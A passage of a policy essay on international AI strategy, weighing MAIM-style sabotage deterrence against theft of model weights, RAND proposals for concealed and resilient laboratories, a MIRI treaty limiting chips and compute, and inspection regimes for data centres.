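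A better offer could also change the rival's mind. With the original stakes, if the chance of reaching an agreement rose from 30% to 60%, negotiation would be worth $30bn. With theft blocked, the rival would then prefer negotiation to every other option. A leading country could therefore reduce the risk of sabotage by offering talks when it tightens its security.

The example also shows a tension within MAIM, because a rival's threat to sabotage a model is hard to believe if the rival would gain more by stealing it. Blocking theft while leaving sabotage possible would make the threat more credible. This is a reason to protect weights from theft even under MAIM, but it also gives the leading country reason to expect more sabotage if it races anyway.

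A developer may find some shift from theft to sabotage acceptable, since it can recover more easily from sabotage than from theft. The shift is much more dangerous if the sabotage could start a war.

### Secure laboratories that inspectors can visit

Mazarr proposes nearly the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would disperse, conceal and reinforce its own so that an attack would fail. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, similarly proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Both plans use ordinary deterrence by denial, with the laboratory as the defender.

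Their weakness is that concealment makes it harder for a rival to know what is happening. Mazarr relies on public assurances and better intelligence to reduce the resulting fear, but he accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. His plan is safest if AI advances as gradually as he expects. If one country suddenly came close to an overwhelming lead, a rival that could neither see nor reach its laboratories might panic.

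MIRI would instead set limits much earlier, on the production of advanced chips or the amount of computing in one place, because governments can monitor factories and large buildings more easily than research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe applications. Such a treaty would also slow useful research and need a credible response to any country that broke it.

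Inspections could let rivals see what a laboratory is doing without weakening its security. The laboratory could keep its weights encrypted and its network isolated while inspectors checked where its chips were and how much power they used. Rivals would then not need to break in to learn whether a huge training run was under way. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest tracking the location of chips and using AI to help inspect data centres.

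Counting chips would not show whether the AI systems running on them had begun to do their own research. To find that out, inspectors might need to see training records or talk to staff, and a rival government could use the visits to recruit a spy or plan sabotage. The two countries would have to decide how much access to allow before either had a reason to hide something.
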